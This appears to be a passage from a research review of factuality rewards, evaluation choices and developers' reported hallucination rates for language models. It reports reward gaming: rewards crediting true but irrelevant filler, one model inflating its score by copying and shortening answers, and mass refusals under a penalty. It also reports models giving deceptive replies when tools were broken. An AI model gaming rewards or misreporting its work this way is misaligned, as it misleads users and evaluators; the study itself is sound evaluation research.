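| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 53.4 / 41.4 | 23.1% | 10.1 | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 95.1 / 0.0 | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% | 10.1% |

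No method significantly beat the base model overall, with two exceptions, both on biographies after the researchers had removed claims irrelevant to the question. FAITH's precision was 37.2 percent, against 28.3 percent for the base model, but only because its answers had shrunk to about three words, with 0.4 supported claims on average. FactGRPO's F1@K was 0.342, against 0.325 for the base model, a real but very small gain.

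The large changes in FactGRPO may not come from its reward, because they had begun in the supervised stage, before the reward was used. Smoothed precision gives no credit for a refusal, so in theory it favours guessing, and on SimpleQA the trained model did abstain half as often and give more than three times as many wrong answers. But after the supervised stage it was already abstaining on only 41.6 percent of these questions, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA had fallen to 23.6 percent. FAITH's biographies likewise shrank from 274 words to 3 in the supervised stage and stayed at that length.

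For all the methods with a separate supervised stage, the training after that stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three points. The benchmark is therefore much more informative about supervised data than about rewards. Amatya and colleagues also trained each method only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary from run to run.

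They conclude that the rewards encourage length, format or brevity more than accuracy, and that FactGRPO's reward gives credit for filler, meaning true claims that don't address the question. For example, in an early run without the relevance term, the model was asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez. It said it might not know him, then explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 on smoothed precision, and the relevance term could have subtracted at most 0.1.

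It is less clear whether training made the model write more filler. The average FactGRPO biography contained 1.1 supported but irrelevant claims, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, the averages were 4.4 for FactGRPO and 4.0 for the untrained model. The reward clearly allows padding, but 400 steps of training did not lead the model to add much. The two original studies, which trained their models for longer, are still the better evidence that precision rewards cause padding.

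### What moves the scores besides training

Several choices in the evaluation changed the results more than the training did.

VeriScore credits claims even when they are irrelevant. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for all the models that write long answers. These figures are upper bounds because the language model that judged relevance also removed many relevant claims. Two human annotators found that its judgments were correct for 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed.

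When Amatya and colleagues checked each biography against its subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the base model's precision fell from 35.1 to 14.0 percent. Wikipedia supported two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FLAME and FactGRPO scored below the base model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A developer could therefore report the same training run as a small loss or a clear gain, depending on the evidence source.

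On TruthfulQA, replacing GPT-4o as the judge with the open model gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the grades and raised the base model's accuracy from 41.6 to 46.6 percent. No training method raised that accuracy by more than two points. FactGRPO and FAITH showed steep losses with both judges.

In F1@K, K is the number of supported facts a response needs for full recall. It is usually set to the median across the models a study tests, so adding a model with short answers lowers it for every model. The base model's biographies score 0.44 with a K of 5 and 0.33 with a K of 29. FactGRPO's one significant gain disappears when K rises from 20 to 23. *Only Say What You Know* also sets K to the median across its tested models, some of which often refuse, so its F1 scores can't be compared with those of other papers.

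The way a model picks its tokens can affect its score as much as a training method does. Before training their DeepSeek model, Ren and colleagues first tested it at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token, and it answered 78.0 percent of SimpleQA questions wrong. At temperature 0.6, averaged over five answers per question, it was wrong 62.5 percent of the time. That 15.5-point difference is slightly larger than the 14.2 points that training removed at temperature 0.6.

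The verifier itself makes mistakes, mostly in one direction. The two annotators labelled 300 claims, and where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. Applied to the base model's biographies, those rates would put the true share of supported claims near 57 percent instead of 35. (This is a rough figure, because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and the rates exclude disputed ones.)

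At these rates, the verifier would reject about two in five claims that the evidence supports. If a rule required support for every claim, an entirely accurate ten-claim answer would pass less than 1 percent of the time.

### Two metrics, two rankings

The ranking of two models can depend on whether a metric counts supported claims or errors. On Alpaca-Fact, KnowRL's answers contained an average of 20.8 supported and 12.3 unsupported claims, compared with 18.2 and 8.4 for FLAME. KnowRL therefore ranks higher on supported claims, but FLAME ranks higher if the metric penalizes unsupported ones. FAITH is the extreme case, because its biographies contained 0.2 unsupported claims each, against 15.6 for the base model. It would rank first on a count of errors and last on a count of supported claims.

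The same disagreement affects the comparison between the two kinds of reward. On Factory-Hard, training Llama-3.1-8B on the graded reward in *Only Say What You Know* lowered precision from 58.9 to 50.1 percent and raised helpfulness from 59.8 to 84.4. Training on Binary RAR had almost the same effect, with precision at 50.8 percent and helpfulness at 82.9. Both runs are failures if judged by hallucination rate and successes if judged by F1@K, which rose by nearly 7 points in each. Neither number is wrong, but choosing between them means deciding how many extra errors a reader should accept for extra information. F1@K sets that tradeoff with a formula that isn't derived from what readers want.

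A score can also rise while answers get worse by almost any standard. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from supplied passages. Their graded reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the passages supported, with no term for length. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 percent, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of text copied from the passages rose from 39 to 73 percent. The share of expected short answers that appeared in the model's answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6 percent. Copying and shortening both raised the reward, because a copied sentence is almost always supported and a short answer has few sentences that can fail.

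Adding a KL penalty kept copying near its starting level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers contained more empty sentences. A penalty for copying made the model decline 64.5 percent of the questions. Pham and colleagues then gave credit only to supported sentences that the model had written itself and that added information beyond the question. They also compared individual sentences instead of whole answers. Across four models and five sets of questions, this reduced the error rate of self-written sentences by 38 percent at the median, and the models wrote 46 percent more supported sentences of their own. Two language-model judges rated the resulting answers about as good as the starting model's, and they did not prefer any of the other trained models to the starting model.

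## What developers report about deployed models

Companies that sell access to language models also have to choose between counting wrong claims and counting answers with errors. They publish most of their figures in system cards, the testing and safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both measures for prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, with web search on.

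### Two error rates for GPT-5

A language model with web access looked for factual errors in each answer. OpenAI's claim-level rate is the share of factual claims with any error, minor or major. Its response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one major error, so the two measures differ in severity as well as in what they count. The figures come from the card's chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

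| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main, its successor | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3, a reasoning model | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking, its successor | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The claim-level error rate fell by 65 percent from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, and the response-level error rate fell by 78 percent. Gpt-5-thinking also made 6 percent fewer correct claims per answer than o3, and gpt-5-main made 13 percent fewer than the model it replaced.

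Human checkers agreed with the grader on 75 percent of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the checkers did. Still, the 25 percent disagreement rate is higher than any claim-level rate in the table, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates.

The card also covers LongFact and the FActScore biographies. To grade these answers, o3 lists the relevant claims in each one, checks them in batches of ten with up to three web searches per claim, and marks each claim true, false or unsure. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* gives error rates of 0.7 to 1.0 percent for GPT-5 and 4.5 to 5.7 percent for o3. After Binary RAR training, 46 percent of the claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies were still unsupported. GPT-5 is a far stronger model, but the measures also differ. If only "false" verdicts count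 as errors, OpenAI's rate is closer to the share of claims that are contradicted than to the share that are unsupported.

### From wrong claims to flawed answers

If each claim is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1 percent of a model's claims are wrong, 5 percent of its 5-claim answers contain at least one error, as do 18 percent of its 20-claim answers and 39 percent of its 50-claim answers. A developer could truthfully describe this model as 99 percent accurate or as making a mistake in nearly one in five 20-claim answers.

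Errors aren't independent in practice. A relation that holds in every case is:

share of flawed answers = wrong claims per answer / wrong claims per flawed answer

If a model gets 1 percent of its claims wrong, its 20-claim answers contain 0.2 wrong claims on average. If every flawed answer had exactly one wrong claim, 20 percent of answers would be flawed. If every claim in a flawed answer were wrong, only 1 percent would be. Real models fall in between, because some questions are much harder than others and because one misunderstanding can make several claims wrong. Suppose a model makes no errors on 19 questions out of 20 but gets a fifth of its claims wrong on the other one. Its overall error rate is still 1 percent, but only about 5 percent of its answers contain an error.

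How strongly errors cluster in the same answers depends on the system and the task. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of questions about supplied documents, found that answers with at least one error contained an average of 4 errors for Gemini, 3 for Google's NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. If each system averaged 0.2 wrong claims per answer overall, then 5, 7 and 13 percent of their answers, respectively, would contain an error. *HalluScore* (2026) found that models' answers on an Arabic benchmark were mostly either fully correct or fully incorrect.

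Legal questions show the opposite pattern. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested systems that retrieve legal texts before answering and found that most errors were isolated, although a few answers contained eight or more unsupported claims. GPT-5 with BM25 retrieval had a lower claim-level error rate on one group of questions than on another (1.6 versus 2.5 percent), but a higher answer-level error rate (22.1 versus 11.1 percent).

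Assuming that errors are independent also gives the wrong result for GPT-5. An average answer from gpt-5-thinking makes about 7.5 claims, of which 0.34 are wrong. If errors were independent, 29 percent of answers would contain at least one, six times the reported 4.8 percent. Clustering alone can hardly explain this gap, because each flawed answer would then need about seven wrong claims, nearly as many as an average answer makes in total. Much of the gap must come from minor errors, which count toward the share of wrong claims but not toward the 4.8 percent.

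### When the two measures diverge

In December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports the share of ChatGPT answers without errors, and notes that error rates per claim are far lower because most answers contain many claims:

| | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without errors, with search | 91.2% | 93.9% |
| Answers without errors, without search | 87.3% | 88.0% |

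The announcement highlights a 30 percent drop in flawed answers, which matches the results with search, but the drop without search was about 6 percent. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, describes the new model more modestly as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

Figures from different cards aren't comparable, even for the same model. According to Aigazine, a news site, the December card gives GPT-5 Thinking a claim-level rate of 1.1 percent and a response-level rate of 7.3 percent. The August figures were 4.5 and 4.8 percent. OpenAI may have used a later version of the model, but a change in the prompts or the grading seems more likely to have moved the two rates in opposite directions. For example, a grader that splits answers into more claims lowers the claim-level rate without making any answer more accurate.

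The April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 contains the clearest case of claim-level and response-level accuracy diverging within one test. The test used conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3 percent less often, because it made more claims per answer.

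The card doesn't give the underlying rates, but a small increase in length could produce this result. Suppose the 23 percent is a drop in the error rate per claim, from 5 to 3.85 percent, and errors are independent. At 20 claims per answer, the share of answers with an error would fall from 64 to 54 percent. If the new model wrote 25 claims instead, the share would be about 62 percent, only 3 percent lower in relative terms than at the start. Whether readers gained depends on whether they wanted the five extra claims. The same card lowers the scores of long answers on HealthBench, because longer answers have more chances to meet the rubric's criteria, but it doesn't adjust the factual error rates for length.

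A claim-level improvement can also be hard to interpret without knowing how long the answers are. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that, according to OpenAI, the model made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance. If that is a count per answer, part of the drop could come from shorter answers.

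OpenAI's later system cards use response-level measures. For GPT-5.6, in July 2026, OpenAI took conversations in which users had flagged an error and reported how often the model's answer contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones much less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures and reports substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

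OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 4.2 percent on an "internal hallucination benchmark" and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2 percent. The 4.2 percent figure, the best-known number for Astra, may measure misleading claims about the model's own capabilities rather than factual accuracy in the sense used here. The announcement lists the benchmark under alignment and describes a test of such claims on which Astra did three times better, which fits the two scores.

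Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found archived copies of the announcement in which Astra's reported rate changed from 4.2 to 2 percent and back within about a day. OpenAI attributed its corrections to normal noise between evaluation runs. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

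### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

Neither error rate shows how often a model declines to answer. SimpleQA results do. The GPT-5 card gives the shares of right and wrong answers for models without web access. The other columns follow by arithmetic:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of all replies that aren't right | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% | +15 |
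| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% | +8 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% | −20 |

OpenAI's web article on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the two mini models as its example. Of the five models, gpt-5-thinking-mini ranks fourth on accuracy but gives the fewest wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, it ranks third, and it would have scored slightly higher by declining every question.

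OpenAI computes the hallucination rate over all questions, but AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, divides the wrong answers by the questions that the model didn't get right, as in the second-to-last column. GPT-5.5 scored 86 percent on this measure. It was right on 57 percent of the questions, so it was wrong on about 37 percent and abstained on 6. As the newsletter writer karozieminski explains, the score doesn't mean that 86 percent of its answers were wrong. A model that was right on 20 percent of the questions, wrong on 40 and abstained on 40 would have a much lower hallucination rate, 50 percent, despite making more errors.

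Anthropic also reports abstention separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), gives results for a multilingual test of factual knowledge. The model replied "unsure" to 55.2 percent of the questions and was wrong on 12.1 percent, the lowest error rate of the models compared. If the remaining replies were all correct, it answered about a third of the questions correctly. In a separate test, the model rejected 80.0 percent of false premises in questions, compared with 76.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

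### What developers disclose about the reward

OpenAI's documents describe the goal of factuality training more fully than the method. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes part of GPT-4's accuracy to training on data from earlier models such as ChatGPT. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says that reducing factual hallucinations was "one of our focuses" in training, both when the model searches the web and when it relies on its own knowledge. None of the OpenAI documents discussed here states whether the company used a response-level or a graded reward for factual accuracy.

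The GPT-5 card is more specific about related behaviour. To reduce sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. For tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, such as a search with a broken tool, it "rewarded the model for honestly admitting it can not complete the task". This resembles a reward for abstention, but the card doesn't give the size of this reward relative to the reward for success, which would determine when the model should give up. After this training, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive replies in 11 percent of tests with broken browsing tools, compared with 61 percent for o3.

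The Chinese company Baichuan has disclosed more. Its report on Baichuan-M3 describes the model's salience-weighted penalty for false claims. Wizwand's leaderboard *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu* lists the model with and without this fact-checking stage. With it, the checker refuted 2.45 percent of claims and couldn't settle 2.07 percent. Without it, those rates were 4.68 and 3.64 percent. This suggests that the reward helped, but it doesn't show whether a response-level version would have done better or worse.

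### Why the results don't reveal the reward

A model's behaviour is weak evidence of which reward trained it. GPT-5.5's longer answers with fewer errors per claim could result from a precision reward, or the model could simply know more. The frequent abstentions of gpt-5-thinking-mini could result from a ternary reward or from supervised examples of "I don't know" alone. In the re-runs by Amatya and colleagues, the supervised stage caused most of the large changes, before the reward was applied.

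Several other things also change between releases. Search access cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's share of flawed answers from 12.0 to 6.1 percent with no change in training, a bigger difference than the one between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI also found that larger models in the GPT-5.6 family tended to be more accurate. For Astra, OpenAI describes alignment changes ranging from what went into the pre-training data to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning.

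Training for unrelated goals can also affect abstention. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to invent an answer. OpenAI traced part of the problem to prompts with strict format requirements, such as an instruction to output only an integer. The model followed the format instead of pointing out that the image was missing. Someone who saw only the wrong answers could easily have blamed a factuality reward that encouraged guessing.
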